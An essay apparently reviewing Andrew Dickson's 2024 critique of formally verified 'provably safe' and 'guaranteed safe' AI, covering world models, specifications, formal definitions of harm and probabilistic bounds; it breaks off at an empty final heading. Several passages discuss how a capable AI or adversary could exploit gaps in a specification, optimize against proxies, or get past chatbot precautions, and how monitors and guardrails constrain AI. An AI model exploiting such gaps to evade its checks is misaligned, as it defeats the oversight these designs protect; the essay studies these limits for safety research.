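# Andrew Dickson on the difficulty of formally specifying what counts as safe

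## The 2024 post and the proposals it answers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a fully described system has a precisely stated property. Chip designers and developers of safety-critical software have used it for decades. In the early 2020s some AI researchers began to argue for a much broader use of it, in which someone should have to prove that the result will be safe before a powerful AI system may act or a dangerous machine may run. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replied that such proofs are out of reach, at least for now, for the dangers people care about most. Part of his argument concerns specification, the need to state mathematically what counts as harm before anyone can prove that a thing is harmless.

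The post appeared on August 19, 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, and a narrated version followed eight days later. There is little to report about its author. *All of Andrew Dickson's Comments + Replies*, a page on the related Alignment Forum, shows two short comments and no profession or employer. In one comment, he recommends synthetic biology as a comparison for thinking about AI risk, and DNA synthesis is the example he uses most in the post. In the post, he writes as one of a community of "engineers and computer scientists".

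### Proving a property of a program

Suppose a small program drives a machine with two motors. It keeps one number for each motor: +1 for forward, −1 for reverse, 0 for stopped. Running the motors in opposite directions would tear the machine apart, so the engineer specifies that the product of the two numbers is never −1. That forbids two of the nine possible combinations. The engineer proves this property by showing that the program starts in a permitted combination, with both motors stopped, and that no step it can take leads from a permitted combination to a forbidden one. By induction, the program never reaches a forbidden combination, however long it runs and whatever commands it receives. A tester would instead run the program many times and watch what happens.

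But the theorem covers only the two numbers. If an electrician swaps the wires on the second motor, the program can hold both numbers at +1 and the proof will still be correct, but the motors will pull against each other. The proof also doesn't rule out driving the machine forward into a wall, because the engineer never wrote down anything about walls. This omission is a small example of a specification gap, the difference between what people mean by "safe" and what the written specification says. With two motors, an engineer can check the wiring and add a line about walls. This is harder to do for the viruses, drones and AI systems covered by the proposals Dickson criticizes.

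### Proof as a condition for running a machine

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the more sweeping of the two proposals Dickson answers. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro works at Beneficial AI Research. They assume an adversary equipped with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board. They think mathematics would restrain such an adversary where training models to behave well would not, because no system, however clever, can do what is provably impossible.

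Their scheme relies on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Such code comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. Special hardware would check the proof and refuse to run any code that lacked one. An AI may write both the code and the proof, since checking a proof is far easier than finding it. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the Metamath proof system that is only 300 lines of Python. Because a simple program can check such a proof, called a proof certificate, people could use the work of an AI they do not trust.

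Tegmark and Omohundro consider a terrorist group that uses AGI to design a lethal virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under their scheme, a proof requirement would block the plot at every stage. The design software would release only designs that were "provably safe for humans", and neither the DNA synthesis machines nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety. Dickson quotes this passage and doubts that such proofs are practical. They would be worth a great deal of money even if AI posed no new danger, so if they were remotely practical, several examples should come to mind, and he knows of none. That is a reasonable inference about the technology of 2024, but it counts for less against Tegmark and Omohundro, who concede that the AI needed to produce the proofs did not yet exist and base their hopes on its being developed.

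Dickson also disagrees with Tegmark and Omohundro about what is hardest. They describe four steps in making proof-carrying code: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, generating code that meets it, and generating the proof. They think generating the code and proof is the really hard part. They leave the specification to humans, with AGI helping to make sure that it includes every desirable property, and suggest starting with easy cases, such as a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials. Dickson grants that AI will probably help with the proving, but he thinks the greatest obstacles come earlier, in modeling the world and specifying what must not happen in it.

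Tegmark and Omohundro base the claim in their subtitle, "the only path to controllable AGI", on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that because a computer has finitely many states, if some safety property of it has no proof, there must be a way to violate the property, and a capable enough AGI may find it. This argument works for a computer whose states and rules someone has written out in full. A proof about harmless DNA would need the rules for a virus inside a human body, and the argument doesn't help anyone write those out.

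### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) broaden the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, using the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The paper has seventeen authors, including Tegmark, Omohundro and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

The world model is a mathematical description of how a system's outputs change its surroundings. It allows a proof to cover the effects of those outputs, such as whether a robot's movement ends in a collision. Without a world model, a proof can only relate a program's inputs to its outputs, as with the two motors. Dalrymple and colleagues ask only that the model cover all future effects relevant to the specification, if feasible through a sound overapproximation, meaning a deliberately cautious model that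 covers everything that can really happen and some things that cannot. Human behaviour, for example, is too complex to predict in a way that people could also inspect, so a model might allow each person a range of possible behaviours, and the verifier would check them all.

The safety specification is the mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. It must use the vocabulary of the world model, so it can forbid collisions only if the model includes them. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the best case it supplies a proof certificate. The definition also allows weaker results, such as an upper bound on the probability of failure, although Dickson reads the advocates as mostly promising failure rates of zero.

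In symbols, for a system π, a world model M and a specification φ, the verifier tries to establish that

P_M(π satisfies φ) ≥ 1 − δ

for some small δ that society is willing to accept, with δ = 0 for an outright proof of safety. The probability is a probability inside M. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of how to allow for mistakes in the model. If M is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system that someone has proved safe for n steps will be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, a thousand steps bring that floor down to about 37 per cent. Where the doubt is about φ, they suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them.

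They also rank ways of writing specifications on eight levels, according to how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

- Level 0: there is no specification.
- Level 1: human judges assess the system by intuition and preference.
- Level 2: people write the specification in ordinary language and a black-box AI interprets it.
- Level 3: people write formal specifications by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to express.
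- Level 4: the specification is a logical formula at the top, but neural networks connect some of its human concepts to physical states.
- Level 5: AI composes the specification out of parts, and humans audit every part.
- Level 6: people write formal specifications by hand for comprehensive properties, with substantial effort.
- Level 7: the specification encodes everything that humans might want, in all contexts.

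The two-motor property belongs at Level 3, as do many of the rules that keep robots from colliding with things. Engineers who design automatic controllers routinely write such rules. A guarantee that a DNA synthesizer never makes anything harmful requires a higher level. Dalrymple and colleagues say that specifications become harder to create as AI systems work in more general and open-ended settings, so they and Dickson agree that the difficulty exists. Dalrymple and colleagues expect better AI to ease it by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates differ.

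### What the engineers verified on the Mars lander

Dickson uses NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed in the Jezero Crater on Mars in 2021, to show what formal verification can do today. During the final descent, a navigation unit compared pictures from a camera under the lander with stored images of the terrain, so it could correct the craft's course if they didn't match. In *Formal Verification Ensures the Perseverance Rover Lands Safely on Mars*, Hupcey and Campbell describe how engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory checked the unit's design. Because simulation cannot reach every state of such a design, the engineers also used PropCheck, which explores the whole state space and can find an error without anyone having to guess the input that triggers it.

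Hupcey and Campbell conclude that the verified design is "bug-free in all legal input scenarios". Campbell works for Siemens EDA, which makes the tool. The claim is weaker than it sounds, because a property checker looks only for violations of the properties that engineers have given it, and the legal inputs are the ones they have allowed for.

Dickson describes the result as a guarantee about the lander's onboard software. Hupcey and Campbell report only a check on the digital design of the navigation unit, part of which is a programmable chip. The correction helps his case, because nobody proved that the lander would reach the ground intact, or even that the computer would keep working if one of its transistors was defective.

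Dickson estimates how much this leaves out using *A Study on Mars Probe Failures* (Biswal and Annavarapu, 2021), which counts 33 failed and 33 successful probes among those launched between 1960 and 2020. It attributes six of the failures to flawed software or programming. That is about 18 per cent of the failures, which Dickson gives as approximately 20 per cent of the total failure risk. He points out that even if verification removed all of the software risk, the other 80 per cent would remain.

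The study seems to overstate the share of failures due to software. Biswal and Annavarapu's programming category includes wrong commands that people sent to a probe without proofreading them, and a check of the onboard design would not necessarily catch these. They also class the Schiaparelli lander as a software failure, although in their table its troubles begin with a gyroscope. The defective transistor is a real hazard too, since it starts the chain of failures for four of the lost probes in the same table.

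This shows what verification covered in one successful mission. It does not show that proofs could never cover the landing itself, because tools like PropCheck do not attempt that. Self-driving cars are better evidence for Dickson's argument. Lives depend on them, companies have invested heavily in their safety, and engineers use formal verification on their onboard models, but no car comes with a formal guarantee that it will not crash.

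### Five challenges and a conclusion

The main part of the post consists of five challenges, and Dickson pairs each with a limitation that he expects researchers to run into:

1. Mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world, so a guarantee about an AI system's physical behaviour will at best concern a rough approximation of it over a short time.
2. Most of the AI threats of greatest concern, harmful DNA and misinformation among them, are too complex to model physically.
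3. Even a good model would need detailed data about its starting conditions, such as the state of a human body, and for most threats nobody will have such data in the near term.
4. AI, including AGI, is unlikely to transform modelling and specification before superintelligence arrives, and by then the help would come too late.
5. A proof about a physical machine is much harder to check than a proof in mathematics, because someone must also keep inspecting the machine to know that it is the one the proof describes.

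Dickson does not list specification as a separate challenge. He raises it when discussing how to model threats, where he says that a proof about DNA requires a full specification of what counts as harm, and again when discussing help from AI. He writes much more about the difficulty of simulating bodies and brains, which is a separate problem. Even with a perfect simulation of a virus in a human body, someone would still have to decide which outcomes count as harm. Defining harm perfectly would also be of little use without a way to predict which sequences cause it. His extensive evidence that biology is hard to simulate is therefore not by itself evidence that harm is hard to define.

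Dickson's wording varies in strength. Some of the limitations he lists are flat predictions with no date, such as that "we will not obtain strong proofs" about how AI systems behave in the physical world. He is more guarded in the closing section, where he concludes that in the near term formal verification is "highly unlikely to produce strong safety guarantees" against the threats people worry about most. This leaves open what may be possible later. He also wants engineers to keep verifying code, which he expects to help make self-driving cars and drones safer. He thinks tools like PropCheck are worth developing for AI systems that may soon run power plants and water treatment works, where an internal bug could do great damage. He advises researchers to keep looking elsewhere for workable protection against the most serious AI threats.

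## Why harmlessness is hard to define: the DNA, toxicity and misinformation examples

Dickson's main test case is a machine that makes DNA to order, and he takes the details from one of the papers he criticizes. Dalrymple and colleagues include the screening and synthesis of nucleic acids, as Example 4.7, among eight sketches of problems that guaranteed safe AI might solve. An AI "bioengineering agent" would verify that each sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a cautiously chosen bound. Under the safety specification, it must refuse any sequence that someone could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances that damage health, and accept sequences with potential uses that promote health. The world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease.

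Besides a full specification of harm, Dickson replies, this would take high confidence that both the model and the specification are precise enough for people to trust a proof. The two tasks, defining harm and predicting it, come apart in a formula. If H is the set of outcomes that count as harm and M is the world model, the risk of making a sequence x is

risk(x) = P_M(the outcome is in H, given that someone makes x).

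Defining harm means choosing H, and predicting harm means working out the probability.

### Harmful DNA

Example 4.7 defines the specification H poorly, for reasons Dickson doesn't discuss. A fragment of a virus's genome may be useful both to someone developing a vaccine and to someone planning an attack, so under the specification the agent must both refuse and accept it. Someone has to decide how much danger a given benefit is worth, and knowledge of biology can't settle that. The word "applications" is also a problem, because whether an application is harmful depends on who orders the sequence and why, which the proposed world model can't represent because it covers only molecules and disease. It would be unfair to make too much of these problems, since the example has only four short entries and Dalrymple and colleagues present some of their examples as ambitious and unrealized.

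Dickson's own evidence is nearly all about the probability. He points out that a sequence can cause harm in many ways. For example, it might be the genome of a new virus, or it might cause damage from inside the DNA of a person's own cells. Both can result in illness, but each needs its own model. Turning to viruses alone, he argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new one will affect people is to run a complete physical simulation of the virus and a human body over a number of years.

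In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single "minimal cell", which has about two billion atoms and is much simpler than a human cell. Dickson compares this with a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. A year contains about 26,000 periods of 20 minutes, so a year in the life of a body is roughly a billion billion times as much to simulate, before allowing for the greater complexity of human cells or their effects on one another. Modelling a single cell was still the goal in November 2026, when Greenwood (2026), in *Scientists Are Pursuing the Dream of a 'Virtual Cell'*, reported on the winners of the Arc Institute's annual competition to advance the science behind such a model.

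A simulation also needs a starting state, which Dickson treats as a separate challenge. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, with roughly 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. The map takes up 1,400 terabytes, so at that rate a map of the whole brain would take up 1.4 billion terabytes. People had checked only hundreds of the cells by hand. Viren Jain, one of the Google scientists, thought a map of an entire human brain was unlikely in the next few decades.

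These figures are good evidence that nobody will soon certify DNA by simulating a person from the cells up, but weaker evidence that nobody can predict harm well enough. Dickson's argument depends on the word "precisely", whereas Example 4.7 requires an upper limit on risk, which can be crude. Virologists recognize many dangerous viruses by their likeness to known ones, without simulating anybody. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that a more abstract world model can make a specification easier to express and verify, at some loss of accuracy. Dickson's figures don't show whether a model simple enough to compute with could give a limit low enough to let useful sequences through. He may still be right, because a guarantee needs evidence of safety, and a lack of likeness to known pathogens is much weaker evidence of safety than likeness is of danger.

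Dalrymple and colleagues have a bolder reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. Many of the loss-of-control scenarios that worry them involve AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and they reason that if AI can do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument doesn't carry over well to DNA, because an attacker needs only one harmful sequence, while the agent in Example 4.7 has to be right about every sequence that anyone submits.

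### A molecule's toxicity

In his challenge about missing data, Dickson quotes a footnote in which Dalrymple and colleagues admit that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough for safety. They say that whether a molecule is toxic to humans presumably depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Dickson complains that they propose no solution. That is a little unfair, because in the passage he quotes they suggest inferring the missing facts from data and observation and treating the remaining uncertainty conservatively.

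The footnote mentions two kinds of uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty is the kind to which people can attach probabilities. With Knightian uncertainty they have no good basis for any particular probability, so the cautious course is to keep a whole set of possibilities and prepare for the worst of them. The formal definition in the paper's appendix allows for this, since a world model may return a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. If C is that set and δ the acceptable risk, a cautious verifier has to show that

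p(harm) ≤ δ for every p in C.

Suppose three descriptions of how the human liver handles a new molecule all fit the data, but imply chances of serious damage of 0.1, 0.4 and 20 per cent. The verifier has to use the 20 per cent figure and will probably reject the molecule. This uncertainty makes the system less useful but no less safe, provided the true description is among the three. The footnote gives no way to ensure that it is, and to that extent Dickson's complaint is fair.

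So toxicity is mainly a problem of prediction. Defining it also means choosing which doses, people and effects count, but a committee could write those choices down. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification for automated medical research could limit the "pathological potency" of the molecules an AI system identifies. Such a limit still wouldn't define harm, because doctors deliberately treat patients with toxic chemotherapy drugs.

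### Misinformation

Dickson's other example is a chatbot that should never produce misinformation. He again starts with the difficulty of prediction. The person who receives an answer might post it on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger anywhere in the world. The builders of the world model cannot know which in advance, so they would not know whose minds to model.

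He then raises a problem with the definition itself. True statements and authentic photographs can mislead people who see them out of context, and he asks whether such a photograph should count as misinformation or fact. He doesn't answer, and in his conclusion he mentions only threats that are "difficult to formally model", as if the problem were still one of modelling rather than definition.

Unlike the other two examples, the misinformation example shows that even with a perfect forecast of what every reader would come to believe, someone would still have to decide which false beliefs were the chatbot's fault. Suppose somebody posts a genuine photograph of a flooded street from 2012 during this week's storm, with the caption "Flooding in the city centre". A specification requiring unaltered images and true captions would allow the post. The engineer could instead forbid any output that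 leaves a reader with a false belief, but then an accurate news report would break the rule whenever a careless reader misunderstood it.

Dalrymple and colleagues see much the same difficulty in requiring that a chatbot never give harmful advice. They write that "harm" is "a vague predicate", with borderline cases where people disagree about whether anyone was harmed, and they expect similar trouble with a rule against lying. They consider requiring only that the AI never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Engineers would then not need a detailed model of the world, but they would need a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs, which is difficult with black-box models.

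### What a formal definition of harm leaves open

Philosophers have had so much trouble with harm that one of them, Ben Bradley, called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, quote Bradley and then try to define harm mathematically. Halpern also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, which includes a version of their definition in an appendix.

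The definition starts from a causal model, a list of variables with equations for how they affect one another, so that anyone can set one variable by hand and work out what would change. Beckers and colleagues add a variable for the outcome, a utility u between 0 and 1 for each possible outcome, and a default utility d, roughly how well off the person could normally expect to be. An action x harms someone if two conditions hold:

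1. The actual outcome o is worse than the default: u(o) < d.
2. Doing x rather than some alternative x′ caused o rather than a better outcome o′: u(o) < u(o′).

The default is meant to distinguish harming people from merely failing to benefit them. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. If the default is that Robin gets no clubs, Batman's decision doesn't count as harm under the definition either. But if Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and had received new clubs every season, the natural default would be that he gets the clubs, and Batman would harm him by keeping them.

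The notion of causation also goes beyond asking what would have happened otherwise. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. He would have died anyway, yet the heart attack harmed him. Beckers and colleagues get this result by holding fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him and asking what would have happened without the heart attack.

This makes harm precise once someone has supplied the model, the utilities and the default. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default, because "reasonable people can disagree" about it. When two people dispute whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life, the definition represents them as choosing different defaults. People can also disagree about which actions were available. In another example, a self-driving car comes upon a stationary vehicle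 and steers into the safety fence, injuring Bob, its driver. The manufacturer's model contains only two options, hitting the fence or having a worse crash. Bob's model contains a third, in which the car alerts him and he avoids both. Bob therefore has a stronger complaint in his own model than in the manufacturer's, and the mathematics doesn't determine which model to use.

The choice of default can reverse a decision even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern measure harm as how far the actual utility falls below the default or the better alternative, whichever is lower. They imagine a doctor choosing between a medicine that keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5) and an operation that cures the patient completely (utility 1) but has a small probability p of being fatal. If the default is full health, the medicine does 0.5 of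 harm and the operation an expected p, so the operation is less harmful. If the patient has grown used to the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine does no harm and the operation an expected 0.5p, so the medicine is less harmful.

The same thing would happen with the DNA machine. Suppose it refuses a sequence that a laboratory needed for a vaccine, and people fall ill as a result. The refusal harmed them if the default is that they stay healthy, but not if the default is the health they could expect without a new vaccine. Example 4.7 requires the agent both to reject dangerous sequences and to accept useful ones, so a formal version would have to specify a default, which biology cannot provide.

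The rival definition in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), by Richens, Beard and Thompson, compares each action with a default action instead of a default utility, and it gives different amounts of harm from the same facts. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. A second cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Either way, 80 per cent of patients survive. With no treatment as the default action, Richens, Beard and Thompson find that the first treatment harms nobody and the second harms 10 per cent, the patients it kills who would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default and compare all the options at once. Assuming the treatments' effects are independent, they get 16 per cent for the first treatment and 20 per cent for the second. They object that on the rival definition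 a doctor who treated nobody would harm nobody. Both definitions favour the first treatment, but a safety specification that limited harm to 5 per cent would allow it under Richens, Beard and Thompson's definition and forbid it under that of Beckers and colleagues.

Some definitions don't even produce a consistent ranking. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, examine the simple rule that a treatment harms a patient who would have done better on the alternative. They invent three options for latent tuberculosis and rank six outcomes from 1, death within a year, to 6, a cure without side effects:

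| Option | Share of patients and outcome | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1); 5/6 still have latent disease (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant disease (2); 1/2 recover, with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multiple-drug-resistant disease (3); 1/6 recover, without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched treatments whenever the switch helped at least as many patients as it harmed would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and back to no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which cannot produce such a cycle. The choice of treatment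 then depends on the utilities, so somebody must decide whether the difference between dying and having drug-resistant disease is as large as the difference between a cure with side effects and a cure without them.

Their example also shows that defining and predicting are not wholly independent. A trial can measure the average outcome directly, but nobody can see how the same patient would do both with and without treatment, so the trial can only show that the share of patients who do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing is between a half and two thirds. A designer who chooses the patient-by-patient definition therefore also faces a harder prediction problem.

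When more than one person could be harmed, someone must also decide how to add the harms together. Beckers and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to harm one particular person with a policy that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm. The total expected harm is the same, but many people find it worse to single out a victim. Example 4.7 refers to harm to individuals and to "civilisation at large", and a single limit on risk would need a rule for combining the two.

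Dalrymple and colleagues call the causal definition "an appealing starting point" but say that applying it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge". Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether harm occurred is computationally intractable in general, but expect little trouble in practice because their models will have few variables. A model detailed enough to follow an infection through a human body would have a very large number of variables.

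Bengio, a core author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, has since worked on a design that does not need a mathematical definition of harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system trained to give honest probabilities, with a guardrail around it. The designers describe a harmful event in ordinary language, and the guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would make the predicted probability of that event too much higher than if the system stayed silent. This design also needs a baseline, in this case silence, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases in which silence is itself risky require separate analysis. They do not resolve whether the designers have picked the right event, which they call a "very difficult normative question". They think a definition of harm that held up under optimization pressure would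 arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say their own event need not be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. But the guardrail checks only for that event, so it could let through an answer that causes some other harm.

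## How a poor specification undermines a proof of safety

Dickson wants a full and precise specification before anyone trusts a proof about DNA, but he doesn't explain how an imprecise one could undermine a proof that contains no mistakes.

The inference from a proof to real safety has three premises:

1. In the world model M, everything the system can do satisfies the specification φ.
2. M covers everything that can really happen.
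3. Every outcome that satisfies φ is one that people would accept as safe.

If all three premises are true, the system is safe. The proof establishes only the first, and a gap in the specification can make the third false. But the third premise requires only that whatever meets the specification is safe. A specification that also forbids many harmless outcomes still supports the inference, so it need not match exactly what people mean by harm. Dickson's demand for a full specification is therefore stronger than safety requires, although a machine that refuses nearly everything is of little use.

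Suppose a hospital pump gives a patient painkiller at the press of a button. The engineer specifies that no dose may exceed 10 milligrams, and the program gives the smaller of the requested amount r and 10. The proof takes one line, since min(r, 10) ≤ 10 for every r. A patient who presses the button ten times in an hour receives 100 milligrams, which in this example is fatal. Each of the ten doses satisfied the specification, and the proof is still correct.

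The engineer then adds a limit of 30 milligrams in any hour and proves that the new program obeys it. Later a pharmacist fills the pump with a solution ten times as strong as the model assumes, and the patient receives 300 milligrams. This time the specification was adequate, but the second premise failed. Dalrymple and colleagues mention real such cases, in which attackers broke into formally verified systems by interfering with the physical properties of the hardware.

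The same reasoning works with probabilities. Let δ be the proved limit on the chance of violating φ, m the chance that the model fails to cover what happens, and g the chance of an outcome that satisfies φ but is harmful anyway. Then

P(harm) ≤ δ + m + g.

If m is 1 per cent and g is 5 per cent, cutting δ from 0.1 per cent to zero lowers the limit from 6.1 per cent to 6 per cent. More proving can't reduce g or help anyone estimate it, because the verifier doesn't check the engineer's intentions. A proof based on a poor specification can still be true, and the second version of the pump does prevent the overdose caused by repeated pressing, but the proof covers less than the phrase "provably safe" suggests.

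### Why an adversary makes the gap worse

A small g may be tolerable when nobody is looking for the gap. If one possible request in ten million falls into it, a million ordinary requests made without regard to the gap have roughly a 10 per cent chance of hitting it at least once, but an attacker who can work out where it is needs only one request.

Dalrymple and colleagues use this kind of argument against relying on tests. They argue that in adversarial settings, somebody may always be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, unless there is a strong guarantee to the contrary. For example, testers examined ChatGPT in detail for several months before its release, and users found ways around its precautions within a day. But a proof rules out only the attacks that violate φ. An attacker can still look for harm that φ permits, so anyone who relies on a proof for this reason also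 needs a very good specification.

They accept this when they discuss proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for complicated ideas like harm. A proxy may match people's judgements well in normal situations but stop matching them once something optimizes for the proxy. This is Goodhart's law, often stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification "may need to be highly accurate", especially for an AI system that is good at planning.

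In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, the AI itself could be the optimizer, submitting code and proofs until something passes. Dalrymple and colleagues rule out specifications that reward a system without limit, so a system can satisfy the specification φ completely and then has no reason to push further. That should restrain an AI whose only aim is to satisfy φ, but an AI with some other aim can still choose the output that best serves that aim from all those that satisfy φ.

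A commenter on Dickson's post who favours proof-carrying code still calls the proposals "wildly unrealistic". The commenter thinks it is feasible to prove that a program behaves as its author wants, even under attack, but harder to prove that it is no threat to anything else. The commenter's example is a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a database server on the internet and triggers a bug that nobody knows about. A specification that forbade the program to affect anything at all would be useless. To permit normal requests but forbid the series that triggers the bug, the proof would have to cover the code of every system the program might contact. The commenter thinks harmful DNA presents the same problem in a much murkier setting.

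The intention in this example is clear enough, since nobody wants the program to break other people's servers. But we lack a model in which "break" has a definite meaning for a server whose faults are unknown. So the example mainly concerns the second premise, and it affects the specification because φ can only use terms that the model contains. Omohundro's general answer to such worries is that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified, and he expects a dangerous period while older systems remain in use. This is a good answer for databases, because the program's author would have much less to prove if someone replaced the server with one that provably survives any sequence of legal requests. It doesn't carry over to the DNA case, because nobody can replace the human body with a version designed for verification.

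In the other exchange, Omohundro uses bridges to answer Dickson's prediction that proofs about the physical world would at best cover rough approximations over short periods. He says many of the world's five million bridges have lasted for hundreds of years because engineers follow precise rules whose limits they understand. He says AI could translate those rules into the language of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and then prove that a new design obeys them. The record of bridge engineering supports him. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

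A second commenter objects that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could obey every rule and exploit the places where the rules fail to capture what makes a bridge sound. The commenter doesn't describe such a design, so how easy it would be to produce one is a matter of judgement. But rules can also omit something important by accident. Omohundro brings up the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and struck one of its piers, killing six people. He asks whether its designers could have planned for that in the 1970s. If the rules had included nothing about ships, a proof that the bridge met them could have been correct and the bridge would still have collapsed.

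Omohundro then concedes that current engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries. He says he brought up bridges to answer a point about durability, and that a formal check would at least show everyone that the designer had followed the rules. To deal with adversaries, he proposes examining every action open to "adversaries in the specified class", ruling out whole regions of possibilities at a time. This would improve on a list of design rules, since the search would find weaknesses that the rules don't cover. But someone still has to specify the class. If it includes people who overload the bridge but not people who tamper with the steel, the proof won't cover tampering.

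### Bounds on risk instead of certainty

Agustín Martínez Suñé, another commenter, objects that Dickson misread the advocates as promising failure rates of zero. He points out that the 2024 paper calls for a quantified limit on the probability of failure and allows verifiers of different strengths.

The paper supports Dickson on this point. It ranks verifiers on eleven levels, from no quantitative guarantee at Level 0 to a proof short enough for people to read at Level 10, and says that strong guarantees need Level 8 or above. At Level 8 the verifier reports how much of the space of possibilities it has covered, and at Level 9 it gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure, relative to the world model. Dickson replies that some approaches escape his criticism only because even Level 0 technically counts as guaranteed safe AI. He is mistaken, because the paper's definition requires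 a quantitative guarantee.

Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, makes a similar objection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, where she calls the choice between complete certainty and mere estimates a false dichotomy. Someone might prove that two subsystems never run at the same time, or that a subsystem has at most a 1 per cent chance of overheating during its whole period of operation. A weaker proof would show only that a computer's estimate of that chance approaches a correct limit the longer the computer runs.

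Dickson's better reply is that such bounds are of little interest for the worst threats. A machine that makes a bioweapon 1 per cent of the time offers little reassurance when one failure could be catastrophic and people are trying to cause it. He therefore thinks useful guarantees would have to be at or very near 100 per cent, and invites readers to suggest a counterexample.

The strength of this reply depends on what the 1 per cent refers to. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

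1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

which supports Dickson. But if 1 per cent is a limit on the chance of any success during the machine's working life, as in Ammann's example, further attempts don't raise it. Keeping the total over 100 independent attempts down to 1 per cent would take a limit of about one in 10,000 on each. That is a probabilistic guarantee and not a proof of zero risk. Dickson's phrase "very close" leaves room for it, so by this point the two sides are arguing less about whether zero is necessary than about whether anyone can reach very small numbers.

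Dickson also believes that a guarantee with 50 per cent confidence would need nearly as much modelling as one close to 100 per cent, because both would require extremely detailed simulations. Taken literally, this is false. A DNA machine that flips a coin and refuses half of all orders makes any given sequence at most half the time, so the chance of harm from a single order is at most 50 per cent. Proving this requires no biology, but the guarantee is nearly useless, because someone who submits the same order seven times has a 99 per cent chance of getting the sequence. A machine that refuses 99 orders in 100 at random meets the 1 per cent limit, but it turns away almost every honest customer and still makes the sequence for 63 per cent of people who try 100 times. Weak limits can therefore be easy to prove, but these ones fail against a persistent attacker. A useful guarantee has to separate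 dangerous orders from harmless ones, and Dickson is right that this takes knowledge of what sequences do.

Errors in the model add up in a similar way. The formula in the 2024 paper, (1 − ε)ⁿ, gives a floor of about 0.37 after a thousand steps if the error rate is one in a thousand per step. This assumes that, as long as the model has been right so far, the chance of an error at the next step is at most ε, whatever happened in the earlier steps. If ε is only the overall chance of an error at each step, the errors could be spread so that exactly one of the thousand steps goes wrong in every run, and the guaranteed floor is then 1 − nε, which is zero. An adversary can also steer the system towards situations that the model describes badly, and an ε measured in ordinary use is then too low.

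To handle long time horizons, Ammann proposes verifying a system for a short period, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification for the next period. Ten steps at the same error rate leave a floor of 99 per cent. But a hundred periods of ten steps still make a thousand steps, so the method helps only if engineers learn something between periods. She recommends a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and hands control to a more cautious system when they differ. This would help with the pharmacist's mistake if the monitor tracked the patient's breathing. If the model correctly predicted the effect of 100 milligrams, however, the monitor would not help with the ten presses of the button, because events would match the prediction and φ would permit the presses.

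The dispute about probabilities therefore does not change the specification gap. Both δ and ε can be tiny while g is large. Spreading probability over several candidate specifications, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, reduces the danger only if at least one candidate forbids the harmful outcome and has enough probability to affect the result.

### Whether AI can supply the specification

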